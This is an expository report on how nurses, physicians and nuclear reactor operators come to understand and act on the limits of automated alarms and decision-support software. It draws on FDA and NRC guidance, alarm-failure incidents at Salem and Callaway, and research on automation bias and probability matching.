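# How operators come to understand the limits of automated alarms and decision-support outputs

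## Alarms, advisory outputs and what regulators check

Automated alarms and decision-support software help people look after things that nobody can watch closely all the time, such as the patients on a hospital ward or the pumps, valves and temperatures of a nuclear power plant. An alarm may sound for nothing or fail to sound in an emergency, and software may give advice that does not fit the patient or the plant. Operators, the people who must interpret these outputs and act on them, need to know when to doubt them. They include nurses, physicians, people who use medical devices at home and the licensed staff of reactor control rooms.

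In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees nuclear plants. Both want evidence that people can use the equipment safely. The NRC's concern stems largely from accidents. Its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), the manual agency staff use to evaluate control-room designs, cites studies that found that errors stemming from poor control-room design, procedures and training contributed significantly to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and other accidents.

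### Alarms and advice

An alarm alerts an operator to a condition that needs a timely response. In a control room, the alarm system compares sensor readings with preset limits, or setpoints. For example, when the water level in a steam generator rises past its setpoint, a tile lights up or a line appears on a screen, usually with a sound. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NRC, 2020) lists four functions for such a system: to alert operators to a deviation, to inform them of its nature and priority, to guide their first response, and to confirm whether that response worked. A written alarm response procedure gives further details, including the sensor behind the alarm, the possible causes and the actions to take. Operators need it most when an alarm is unfamiliar or does not fit what they believe about the plant.

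An advisory output is a diagnosis, risk score, recommendation or next step that software offers and a person may accept or reject. Control rooms have had fewer advisory outputs than alarms, but engineers have built prototypes. *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype*, from Idaho National Laboratory, describes software that would detect a fault, check that it is real, diagnose it, recommend a response and then help the crew follow the recovery. The operator still makes the decision. *Computerized operator support systems to aid decision making* (2015) likewise classes these tools as advisory systems, not automated control.

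Hospital software produces both alarms and advisory outputs. One program may scan a patient's record for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alert the nurse. Another may give the physician a ranked list of treatments to consider for a patient diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software that produces the ranked list can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so outside FDA review, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a clinician's judgement without directing it, and must let the clinician independently check the basis of the recommendation. The sepsis software is still a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a decision under time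 pressure.

The FDA also treats similar programs differently depending on how quickly a clinician must act. It does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to oversee a program with the same functions that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The agency reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of a recommendation. As a result, the FDA has no routine occasion to review how well clinicians understand advisory software that meets all four conditions, though it notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth.

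### How outputs fail

A limit is a condition in which the output is wrong, missing or late, or one that the system was not built to detect. The most familiar example is the false alarm. Sensor readings drift and pick up electrical noise, so a reading can briefly cross its setpoint when nothing is wrong, and a broken sensor can keep it there. Designers reduce the problem by comparing several sensors that should agree. Even so, the NRC lists too many false alarms among the "all too common" deficiencies of control-room alarm systems.

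A miss is a real event without an alarm. A setpoint may be too lax, or the alarm may come too late to be useful. Designers also remove some alarms because a major disturbance can set off so many at once that the crew cannot sort them. For instance, low pressure is normal while a reactor starts up, so the system may drop the low-pressure alarm in that mode and restore it in normal operation. The NRC distinguishes filtering, which makes the alarm unavailable to the crew, from suppression, which hides it but lets the crew call it up. Either can remove useful information. If the system shows only the alarm for a cause and drops the alarms for its effects, operators lose the signs that would have confirmed the cause was real.

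Bad or missing inputs are hard to notice because a score computed from incomplete data can look like any other score. The FDA therefore recommends that advisory software show when input values are missing, corrupted or unexpected. In one of its examples, a program uses daily step counts to suggest follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease and shows the clinician how many days had no step data.

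Even when the inputs are good, a case may fall outside what the system was designed for. A hospital may, for example, use a program on a group of patients it was never tested on. The FDA asks developers to describe their data and clinical studies in enough detail for a clinician to notice this, including any subgroups in which performance was untested or highly variable. The equivalent in a control room is a plant condition for which the designers never validated their alarm filtering.

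When an alarm system fails silently, operators can easily take the absence of alarms to mean that nothing is wrong. On 13 December 1992, the overhead alarm panels at Salem Unit 2, a reactor in New Jersey, stopped working for about 90 minutes without the operators' knowledge. NRC inspectors (1993) concluded that someone on the shift had most likely typed the wrong keys at a workstation while a panel switch was in the wrong position. The alarm computer then waited for further commands and displayed no alarms. The newly installed system did not indicate that it had failed, and nobody had trained the operators to check it routinely. A traditional test button would not necessarily have helped, because in conventional control rooms, the NRC explains, these buttons check the lamps but not the signal processing behind them.

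Something similar had happened two months earlier at the Callaway plant in Missouri. All the main control-room alarms were not working at 1 a.m. on 17 October, and the operators did not know. Engineers discovered the problem on 19 October while reviewing operating data, according to the NRC inspection team.

Neither event caused an accident. *Loss of Annunciator and Computer System Events* (Ibarra, 1993), an NRC staff study, counted 110 substantial losses of alarms or plant computers between January 1985 and March 1993, or about 0.14 per reactor per year. The alarm losses of known length lasted about two hours on average. Ibarra concluded that they add little risk while a plant runs at normal power, because other instruments carry the same information and most emergency procedures rely on indications other than alarms. Among 319 reports of reactor trips (rapid shutdowns) from 1991 and 1992,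 Ibarra found none that operators failed to prevent because an alarm panel was dead.

That reassurance does not extend to reactors that are shut down or at low power. More than half of the alarm losses occurred in those states, when many automatic safety functions are unavailable and people must act by hand. Ibarra left those states out of the risk calculation because the NRC lacked adequate models of human reliability for them. The count of alarm losses was probably also too low, since plants did not have to report every loss.

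### Measures of accuracy

Three measures describe how often a yes-or-no alarm is right. Sensitivity is the share of real events that set it off. Specificity is the share of non-events in which it stays quiet. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that signal a real event, which is closest to what a nurse wants to know when the alarm sounds.

An alarm can have high sensitivity and specificity and still be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that an alarm has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

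| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are real, a positive predictive value of about 16%. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same alarm would give 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, and the value would rise to 69%. A nurse who moves from an intensive care unit to a general ward may therefore find that alarms from the same software are much less likely to be real.

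The table also gives the chance that a patient without an alert has sepsis, which is roughly 1 in 440 while the alarm works. If the alarm has failed unnoticed, the chance is 1 in 50, the same as the rate on the ward, because the absence of an alert then carries no information.

These measures do not apply directly to everything an operator sees. A risk score has a sensitivity only once someone chooses the threshold above which it counts as positive, and lowering the threshold catches more real events but also causes more false alarms. Specificity is hard to define for a monitor that runs continuously, because there is no natural way to count the occasions on which it correctly gave no alarm. A ranked list of treatments has no positive predictive value in the ordinary sense.

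### Knowing, noticing and acting

"Understanding" a limit can mean being able to state it, recognising it when it occurs, or acting correctly in time. A nurse may be able to say that a sepsis score is unreliable when laboratory results are missing, yet not notice on a busy shift that a patient's low score depends on a blood test nobody has run. Noticing helps the patient only if the nurse then examines them or gets the test done before they deteriorate.

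People can fail at any of these points. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) warns of designs that cause users to fail to perceive, read, interpret, understand or act on information from a device. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, is one reason a person who can state a limit may still not act on it. Conversely, a physician who cannot explain a program's weaknesses may still catch its errors by examining every patient out of habit.

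The problem at Salem on 13 December was that operators did not know the overhead alarms had failed. The plant had no procedure for a loss of alarms and had given no simulator training on one. Yet operators responded well when the NRC team watched them handle several events in a simulator without the overhead alarms. A written question about what to do when the panel fails would not have shown that they could miss the failure itself.

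### Who tests and who reviews

Manufacturers run most of the tests on medical devices, and FDA staff review the results they submit. The FDA recommends submitting human-factors data when a manufacturer's risk analysis indicates that a user's mistake, or failure to perform a task, could cause serious harm. It gives more weight to the severity of the harm than to its probability, because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and many errors are discovered only when someone watches people use the device. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law.

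States, territories and other governing bodies, not the FDA, license the clinicians who use these devices, and hospitals usually arrange the training on particular equipment. The FDA therefore reviews the alarms but has no direct control over the competence of the clinicians who respond to them.

Nuclear regulation links the two more closely. The company that applies to build or modify a plant analyses the operators' tasks, designs the alarms and displays, and tests the result with crews. NRC staff review that work. The utility writes the operating procedures and trains its staff, also under NRC review. The NRC also licenses everyone who operates the controls of a power reactor.

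US federal regulations, set out in the eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, require a written examination and an operating test. Applicants must also show that they have carried out at least five significant control manipulations, either on the plant or on a simulator that models it. According to NRC background material, they also need several years of related experience and extensive classroom, simulator and on-the-job training. The employer certifies the applicant's training. It may also draft both tests, subject to the NRC's prior approval, and grade the written one. These arrangements could change, since the NRC has proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026) reported in July in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

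Regulators draw their evidence from a handful of methods:

- In a written disclosure, the maker describes the intended users, the inputs, the validation and the known weaknesses of the product.
- In a comprehension test, testers question people about what they have read or learned; device makers use the term knowledge task for such questions when they cover information that observation alone would not test.
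- In a human factors validation test, representative users carry out the critical tasks of a finished device, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm, usually in simulated conditions.
- In an integrated system validation, crews work through scenarios in a simulated control room against acceptance criteria that the designers set in advance.
- In a training review, the regulator checks whether the employer built its programme on an analysis of the job and tested trainees on what that analysis identified.
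- In a licensing examination, a reactor operator answers written questions and demonstrates the work in an operating test.

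## Why people who know a limit may not act on it

Since the early 1980s, psychologists and engineers have tried to explain why people who know a system's weaknesses may not use that knowledge when something goes wrong. Much of the early work followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2017) writes that the finding that operators had erred led to calls to remove them from such systems. Two papers from 1983 helped explain why removing them would only make the problems worse.

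### Knowledge that does not come to mind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers operators whose job is to watch an automatic system and take over when it fails. They need to understand the process well but seldom use that understanding, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it. Bainbridge compares it to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. Trainees taught only in a classroom, without practical exercises, also do not learn to connect their knowledge with the moments in the job when they will need it. This could explain why the nurse in the earlier example overlooks a missing blood test.

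Operators also need to know what is happening now. Someone who controls a process by hand builds a picture of it from their earlier predictions and decisions. This takes time, and Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. A person who has only been monitoring lacks that picture, and when they have to act quickly, they act on "minimum information". They may know that an alarm is sometimes wrong, but they have had no time to work out whether it is wrong now.

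People also cannot watch for rare faults indefinitely. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms therefore have to monitor for these faults, but it is then unclear who will notice when an alarm itself fails, as happened at Salem. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

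Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and researchers still dispute whether more automation makes people worse at handling its failures. Bainbridge also acknowledges that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice at thinking about the process, so the problem should be greatest where the automation rarely fails. But when frequent alarms are false, operators mostly get practice in confirming that nothing is wrong.

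In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, Rasmussen (1983) distinguished three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and automatic, like riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits and the person has to reason from an understanding of how the system works.

The same instrument can serve all three. An operator holding a flow steady follows the needle of the flowmeter. If the valve is closed and the needle is not where it should be, the operator applies a rule and recalibrates the meter. The operator reasons about the pipework, and perhaps suspects a leak, only if the reading is still wrong after recalibration.

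People find it hard to switch from following rules to reasoning. Rasmussen quotes two Three Mile Island operators' testimony to Congress. One had interpreted a high level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, using an emergency procedure that covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. The other said the crew were still trying to work out which procedure to follow, although none existed for what was happening.

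Reasoning from first principles is slow, and people can attend to only a few parts of a problem at once. They prefer chains of simple steps and seldom go back to try another line of thought. An operator in a hurry is therefore likely to apply the nearest familiar rule, even if, given more time, they could explain why it does not fit. Candidates answering a written question about a limit avoid this difficulty because the question alerts them to the need to reason. Rasmussen's scheme does not predict how often people will misapply a familiar rule, and the paper describes the interference of over-learned routines as very difficult to study.

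### When the alarm sounds and when it is silent

Knowing that an alarm is sometimes wrong is not enough, because false alarms and misses call for different precautions. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting as an alarm indicates when it sounds, from reliance, which is taking no action as long as it is silent.

A rational operator's compliance would depend on the alarm's positive predictive value, and their reliance on its negative predictive value, the share of silent cases in which nothing is wrong. In the sepsis example above, the positive predictive value is about 16% and the negative predictive value is more than 99%, so a nurse would have good reason to doubt the alarm when it sounds and to trust it when it is silent. Time pressure should make both compliance and reliance matter more, since the nurse has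 less chance to look at anything else.

People do not always treat compliance and reliance separately. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. Some had an alarm that caught every failure but sounded falsely in 32 of 80 trials. Others had one that missed 32 of 40 failures but gave no false alarms. The experimenters told these students which kind of error to expect.

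Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to it as quickly as others did to a perfect one, in about 0.4 seconds. They tracked the target less well because they were, sensibly, also watching the gauge. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.7 seconds to respond to real alarms, and their tracking also suffered while the alarm was silent, when they had no need to watch the gauge. Each group had only about eight students. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found no obvious effect of false alarms on performance while the alarm was silent, but they had not designed their experiments to detect one.

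### Matching responses to reliability

Suppose 30% of alarms are real, the operator cannot check them, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. The best policy is to ignore them all, which is right 70% of the time. An operator who responds to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Psychologists call the second policy probability matching, and it is common.

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, and about 10% answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) reported the same proportions in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. The difficulty of the students' main task and the urgency of the alarm changed response rates only modestly,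 which suggests that a busier operator would still respond roughly in proportion to the share of real alarms, though at a somewhat different rate.

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm they could not check, after seeing its true record of correct and false alarms. The average response rates looked much like matching, but individuals behaved quite differently. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. An average can therefore suggest a strategy that few people in the group use.

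### A deterioration alarm on a hospital ward

Misses and false alarms seldom do equal harm in a hospital. Suppose that software warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating, sounding at most once per patient-hour, and that 100 of 10,000 patient-hours contain a real event. With 90% sensitivity, the alarm detects 90 of these events. With 95% specificity, it also sounds in 495 of the 9,900 hours without an event. About 15% of the 585 alarms are therefore real. This percentage is the alarm's predictive value, and Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note that operators often respond slowly, or not at all, when it is low.

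Suppose missing an event is 50 times as bad as having to make a check. Since 15.4% of alarms are real, the average benefit of checking one is about 7.7 times the burden of the check (15.4% of 50). Every alarm is therefore worth checking, and would be as long as more than 2% were real.

| Response to the 585 alarms | Checks | Real events caught | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check every alarm | 585 | 90 | 585 |
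| Check 15% at random | about 90 | about 14 | about 3,900 |
| Check none | 0 | 0 | 4,500 |

These totals assume that a check always catches a real event in time. They leave out the ten events without an alarm, which would add the same amount to every row. The nurse who checks 15% of alarms at random knows exactly how reliable the alarm is, and would answer a question about it correctly, yet misses 76 of the 90 events the software detected. This nurse lacks a rule for using the reliability figure to decide whether to check an alarm.

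Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm when misses do far more harm than false alarms and operators cannot check the alarms. They note that this is the usual practice for collision warnings in airliners. On the ward, a nurse with six patients would hear this alarm about once every three hours. Even at that rate, a check does more harm when the nurse has to leave another sick patient to make it, and above 7.7 units of harm it would no longer be worthwhile.

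### Following the aid against the evidence

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, people overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, they follow wrong advice from the aid without checking it, or despite having better evidence.

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button as they passed points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

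The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

Ignorance does not explain these results. Everyone with the aid remembered afterwards that the instruments were accurate, and on average they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Shortage of time cannot explain the omission errors either, because the students without the aid had the same tasks and the same ten seconds to catch a gauge event. The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

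Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is likely because a wrong directive gives people a reason to be suspicious, but when a directive is missing, nothing reminds them of the training. The same researchers found that two-person crews did no better than individuals. Time pressure should make both kinds of error more common, since following the aid is quicker than checking the instruments.

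### When there is no time to check

A nurse responding to the deterioration alarm might need 10 seconds to notice it, 20 to interpret it, 30 to verify it against the patient and 30 to act, for a total of 90 seconds. If the patient needs treatment within 60 seconds, the nurse must skip a step, and verification is the only one the nurse can skip and still treat the patient. The nurse must then either act on the alarm without verifying it or ignore it. Knowing that 85% of alarms are false does not help, because the nurse cannot tell whether this is one of them.

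Operators might recover the missing 30 seconds if the display put the evidence beside the alarm, or if they practised enough to do the other steps faster. More instruction about the alarm's accuracy would not save them that time. Bainbridge suggested that operators could "buy time" with heavily rehearsed responses, provided that they practised often on a realistic simulator and the training covered every category of failure. The FDA treats time-critical software more strictly because of the same shortage of time.

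In their later experiments, Manzey and colleagues let students check alarms before responding. When a check took about eight seconds, the students checked most alarms, even when only 10% were real. Of the 32 students whose alarms were right 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of their alarms in the second session. Because of this caution, the students completed less of their other work than students who could not check. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference.

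Adding a third task had more effect. When 10% of alarms were real, three of 12 students now ignored more than 90% of the alarms. When 70% were real, students mostly obeyed without checking, but checking was still the most common response when 30% were real. The students had only five seconds to begin a check but unlimited time to finish it, so these experiments show the effect of competing work, not of a deadline too short to complete a check.

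### The case for expert judgement

Experienced operators use context to decide which alarms to answer. A nurse may ignore an alarm because the patient has just rolled onto a sensor, or respond to one because the patient looked unwell an hour ago. A low response rate may therefore be a sign of skill.

Some of the evidence is consistent with this. The students Dixon and colleagues tested agreed with 93% of the false-alarm-prone system's real alarms but only 35% of its false ones. A nurse who was equally selective would catch about 84 of the ward's 90 events, with about 257 checks instead of 585. The total burden would be about 570 units, slightly less than for checking everything. But the students' slow responses suggest that they looked at the gauge before they decided, and the calculation doesn't count the effort of looking.

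In the ward example, skipping a check would be justified only if context reduced the chance that the alarm was real from 15% to below 2%. A single clue could do this only if it were about nine times as common with false alarms as with real ones. A loose sensor might meet that standard, but a general impression that the patient is fine might not.

Professional experience does not guarantee that people will act on a limit they know about either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices did but still made many more errors because of them. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied how pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits used airline-type automation. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation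 and less likely to err, although the experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there. An expert's later explanation of why an alarm seemed false is therefore weak evidence that the expert used context to make the decision.

Recording responses to real and false alarms separately would give better evidence. Someone who matches at random answers the same share of each, while a selective expert answers a much larger share of the real ones. Testers could then vary the time available. If people start verifying again when they have 120 seconds instead of 60, the deadline was the obstacle. If they still follow wrong advice with time to spare, automation bias is more likely, particularly if people without the aid get the same cases right. If a brief reminder of the limit corrects them,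 they knew it but did not recall it. If they handle rehearsed faults well but apply the wrong procedure to a new one, Rasmussen's account fits best. All these comparisons require a record of what each person knew beforehand, because someone who had never learned the limit could make the same mistakes.

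## Written disclosures and comprehension tests

Written disclosures record what information a person had about a limit, and comprehension tests try to measure how much of it they understood. Investigators need to know both to find out whether the person disregarded the limit or had never learned of it.

### What developers of advisory software disclose

Disclosure matters most for advisory software that stays outside FDA device review, because it may be the only evidence that clinicians could have known the software's limits. To meet the fourth condition described earlier, that clinicians can check the basis of each recommendation, the FDA recommends that developers explain:

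- what the software is for, which clinicians should use it and for which patients
- what medical information it needs, how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and how good the data must be
- how the developer arrived at the recommendations (for example, through statistical modelling, machine learning or a panel of experts), what data they used and what the clinical studies found
- what is known and unknown about the individual patient.

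Information about the individual patient should appear in the software's output. The rest can go in the labelling, which includes the instructions for use. Developers may choose another approach that satisfies the condition.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program compares a patient's record with practice guidelines and lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. The physician can see which guidelines the program uses, how the patient's details match the criteria for each treatment, and whether any expected information was missing from the record. A physician who disagrees with the list can trace it to a line in a guideline or an entry in the record.

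A model that has learned from data is harder to explain in a usable way. In another example, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and summarises its performance. The FDA considers this inadequate. The physician cannot tell what information the program took from the record, which variables most influenced the suggestion, or whether the developer tested the algorithm on different cases from those used to build it. The developer also does not break the cases down by site, ethnicity or breast density, so a physician whose patient has dense breasts cannot tell whether the overall performance figure applies to that patient.

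The FDA also rejects a program that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, partly because the physician cannot get the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient. But the agency also warns against information overload, and advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available. Whether a screen achieves this depends on how clinicians read it, so developers can find out only by testing it with them. The FDA says only that developers "may need" to do this in some cases, and gives no sample size or pass mark. In its examples of adequate disclosure, it simply expects the clinician to have enough time and training to understand the guidelines or studies.

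In its advice on medical devices, the FDA is more sceptical about written information. It lists three ways to reduce the risk of use errors, in order of preference: change the design, add a protective measure such as an alert, or give users information and training. Information and training come last because users have to remember the information or look it up, may not have the labelling with them, and forget their training over time. By this reasoning, flagging a missing blood test beside a sepsis score should be more useful than including a paragraph about missing tests in the manual.

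### Software for urgent decisions

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth condition, however complete its documentation, because the FDA expects that clinicians will not have time to review the advice. For example, the agency intends to oversee a program that recommends care for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment. It does not intend to enforce device requirements for a program that recommends either conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon for chronic low back pain.

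The FDA's third condition concerns whether software supports a clinician's judgement or directs it, and the fourth concerns whether the clinician can review the advice. Before January 2026, the agency considered time pressure under both. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that the FDA now considers time pressure only under the fourth.

Some urgent advice may be quick to check. If an alert shows the three abnormal vital signs that triggered it, a nurse can read them in a few seconds. The FDA does not say how long a review should take, so it is hard to tell how the agency would treat urgent software with a very simple explanation. A sepsis alert would remain a device in any case because its output is diagnostic, and its manufacturer may have to show the FDA how well people use and understand it.

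### European rules and nuclear alarm procedures

Unlike the FDA's guidance, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places legal duties on the organisation that uses a system as well as on the company that supplies it. For systems it classes as high-risk, the supplier must provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The supplier must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. The organisation using the system, such as a hospital, must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

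These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Act does not prescribe a test of whether the people assigned to oversee a system understand it, so a hospital could try to demonstrate their competence with anything from an attendance list to an examination.

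Nuclear plants use a more specific document, the alarm response procedure. Each procedure covers a single alarm at a particular plant, and operators consult it while the alarm is active. It lists the possible causes and explains how to confirm that the condition is real and which automatic actions should have occurred. Operators do not have to remember a general warning that sensors can fail, because the procedure tells them to check another instrument. However, they open it only after an alarm sounds, so it would not have helped the operators at Salem, whose alarm panel had gone silent without their noticing.

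### Knowledge tasks for medical devices

Watching people use a device does not always show whether they understand something that matters for safety. In those cases, manufacturers use knowledge tasks, which ask people about it directly. The FDA gives the example of a device that clinicians must never use in an oxygen-rich environment. Testers would first have to tell participants that the room was rich in oxygen, and their behaviour after that would show little about what they understood.

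Comprehension tests can also ask about warnings and about contraindications, which are the conditions in which people should not use a device. People who use a device at home may also need to know that heat or moisture could damage it, that reusing a disposable part is dangerous, or that it needs regular maintenance. A test session of an hour or two is unlikely to show whether they would remember the maintenance.

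The FDA says that the questions should be open-ended and neutrally worded. Compare two ways of asking about the oxygen hazard:

- "Is it dangerous to use this device near oxygen?"
- "Where would you use this device, and where would you not use it?"

Anyone can answer the first question correctly by guessing that a tester probably wouldn't ask about oxygen unless it mattered, but participants have to remember oxygen to mention it in answer to the second. However, someone who knows about the hazard may not think to mention it when asked an open question. Testers can follow up with a more specific question, but they should record the two answers separately, because a clinician at work will not get the follow-up.

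The timing of the question also affects the result. The FDA advises manufacturers to train participants as real users would be trained, then wait before testing them, because people forget. A lunch break may be long enough for some devices, while others need a day or more. Participants should also have the instructions available if real users would, but testers should not tell participants to read them. Looking up the answer is good enough for a home user deciding where to store a device, but less reassuring for a nurse who would need the answer during an emergency.

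The FDA sets no overall pass mark for knowledge tasks. It asks manufacturers to combine the answers with their observations and participant interviews, then look for the cause of each serious problem. If participants misunderstand a warning, the manufacturer has to provide data showing that a rewritten warning or added training works, not just promise to make the change. Developers of advisory software outside device review face a much looser standard and may never have to test their explanations.

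*Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, which FDA issued on 29 May 2026 and planned to apply from 1 August, helps manufacturers decide how much of this evidence to submit. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, describe three categories of submission, and only the third includes a full report of a human factors validation test. Their sample risk table lists a knowledge task, alongside simulated testing, as a way to check that safety measures work.

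In one example, a manufacturer changes the algorithm in a program that detects lesions in the digestive tract. The change affects how well the program finds lesions, but the display, training and labelling stay the same, so the manufacturer needs to submit only a short conclusion and summary, with no new test of users. This is reasonable if the question is whether physicians can operate the program, since they will operate it exactly as before. But it leaves a gap in the evidence about whether physicians understand the program's limits, because one who has learned from experience what kinds of lesion the old version missed may now be wrong about the new one. If the change also required new labelling, the manufacturer would have to consider whether it affected any critical task, and might then have to submit test results.

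### The written examination for reactor operators

Knowledge tasks check whether users understand a few facts about one device. The written examination for reactor operators samples what they know about an entire plant. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, whose current edition dates from 2021, sets 75 questions for every applicant and 25 more for applicants who want to be senior operators, the people who direct the work of a shift. At a plant with a pressurised-water reactor, the questions cover these subjects:

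| Subject | All applicants | Senior applicants only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Emergencies and abnormal events | 26 | 10 |
| Plant systems | 37 | 8 |
| General knowledge, such as procedures and radiation control | 6 | 7 |
| Reactor theory and thermodynamics | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 25 |

NRC staff choose the topics at random, within these subject areas, from a catalogue of the knowledge and abilities that operators need. The catalogues for most existing reactors were developed from an industry analysis that identified more than 28,000 items of knowledge and ability and nearly 800 tasks. Operators and examiners rated the entries by their importance to safety, and the examination normally leaves out low-rated entries. The plant's owner or the NRC then writes the questions. Up to three-quarters may come from existing collections, but at least ten of the 100 must be new and require more than recall.

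Every question has four options, only one of which is correct. Where possible, writers should use common misconceptions as wrong answers, so that applicants who misunderstand the plant are likely to choose them. The NRC distinguishes questions that test memory, for example of an alarm's setpoint, from those that require applicants to understand how systems interact or to predict what will happen. Between 50% and 60% of the 75 general questions must test more than memory. Applicants answer without reference books, apart from any diagrams or extracts that the examiners provide.

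Several sample questions in the NRC's standards concern misleading instruments and automatic equipment. In one, the reactor is at full power when a steam flow sensor fails and gives a high reading. The applicant has to predict how the feedwater valves will respond and what will happen to the water level in the steam generator. This requires understanding how the control system responds to the false reading, not just knowing that the sensor can fail.

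Another question describes a plant that has lost its main feedwater pumps. The auxiliary pumps have started automatically, but the pressure at their inlet has fallen. The applicant must say whether the pumps will switch to another source of water or shut down, and under what conditions. An operator who expected the wrong automatic action might wait for a switch that would not happen.

A third question tests whether applicants know when to stop checking an alarm. During preparations for refuelling, one alarm indicates a low water level in the spent fuel pool and another a high level in the containment sump, where leaking water would collect. Applicants must choose the required immediate action, and one wrong answer is to verify the alarms by looking at the level instruments. The NRC explains that this is generally good practice, but that here the two alarms already confirm each other.

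All three questions give the applicant information that an operator would have to work out. The applicant reads that the steam sensor has failed, whereas an operator would see only a high reading. The refuelling question identifies the two alarms that matter. Question writers do not have to list every alarm that is in its normal state, so applicants can assume that an unmentioned alarm is silent because nothing is wrong. Leaving these alarms out keeps the questions short, but the same assumption misled the operators at Salem.

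### What a pass in the written examination means

An applicant needs 80% to pass, which is 60 of the 75 general questions. Senior applicants need 80% overall and at least 70% on the 25 questions that only they answer. Because the topics are a random sample, the NRC infers that applicants know about the same proportion of the untested material. Someone who scores 80% may therefore be unable to answer about a fifth of the questions the NRC could have asked.

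The true share may be larger, because applicants can guess. If each question has four options, someone who knows 55 of the 75 answers (73%) and picks at random on the other 20 will, on average, get five of those right and score 60 (80%). Plausible wrong answers reduce this effect, because a person with a firm misconception will do worse than someone who picks at random.

The overall score also doesn't show which questions the applicant got wrong. If five of the 75 questions dealt with failed instruments, an applicant could miss all five and ten others and still pass. NRC examiners look through the results for signs of weak training, so they could notice if a whole class made the same mistake. They are less likely to notice it in one person who passes comfortably.

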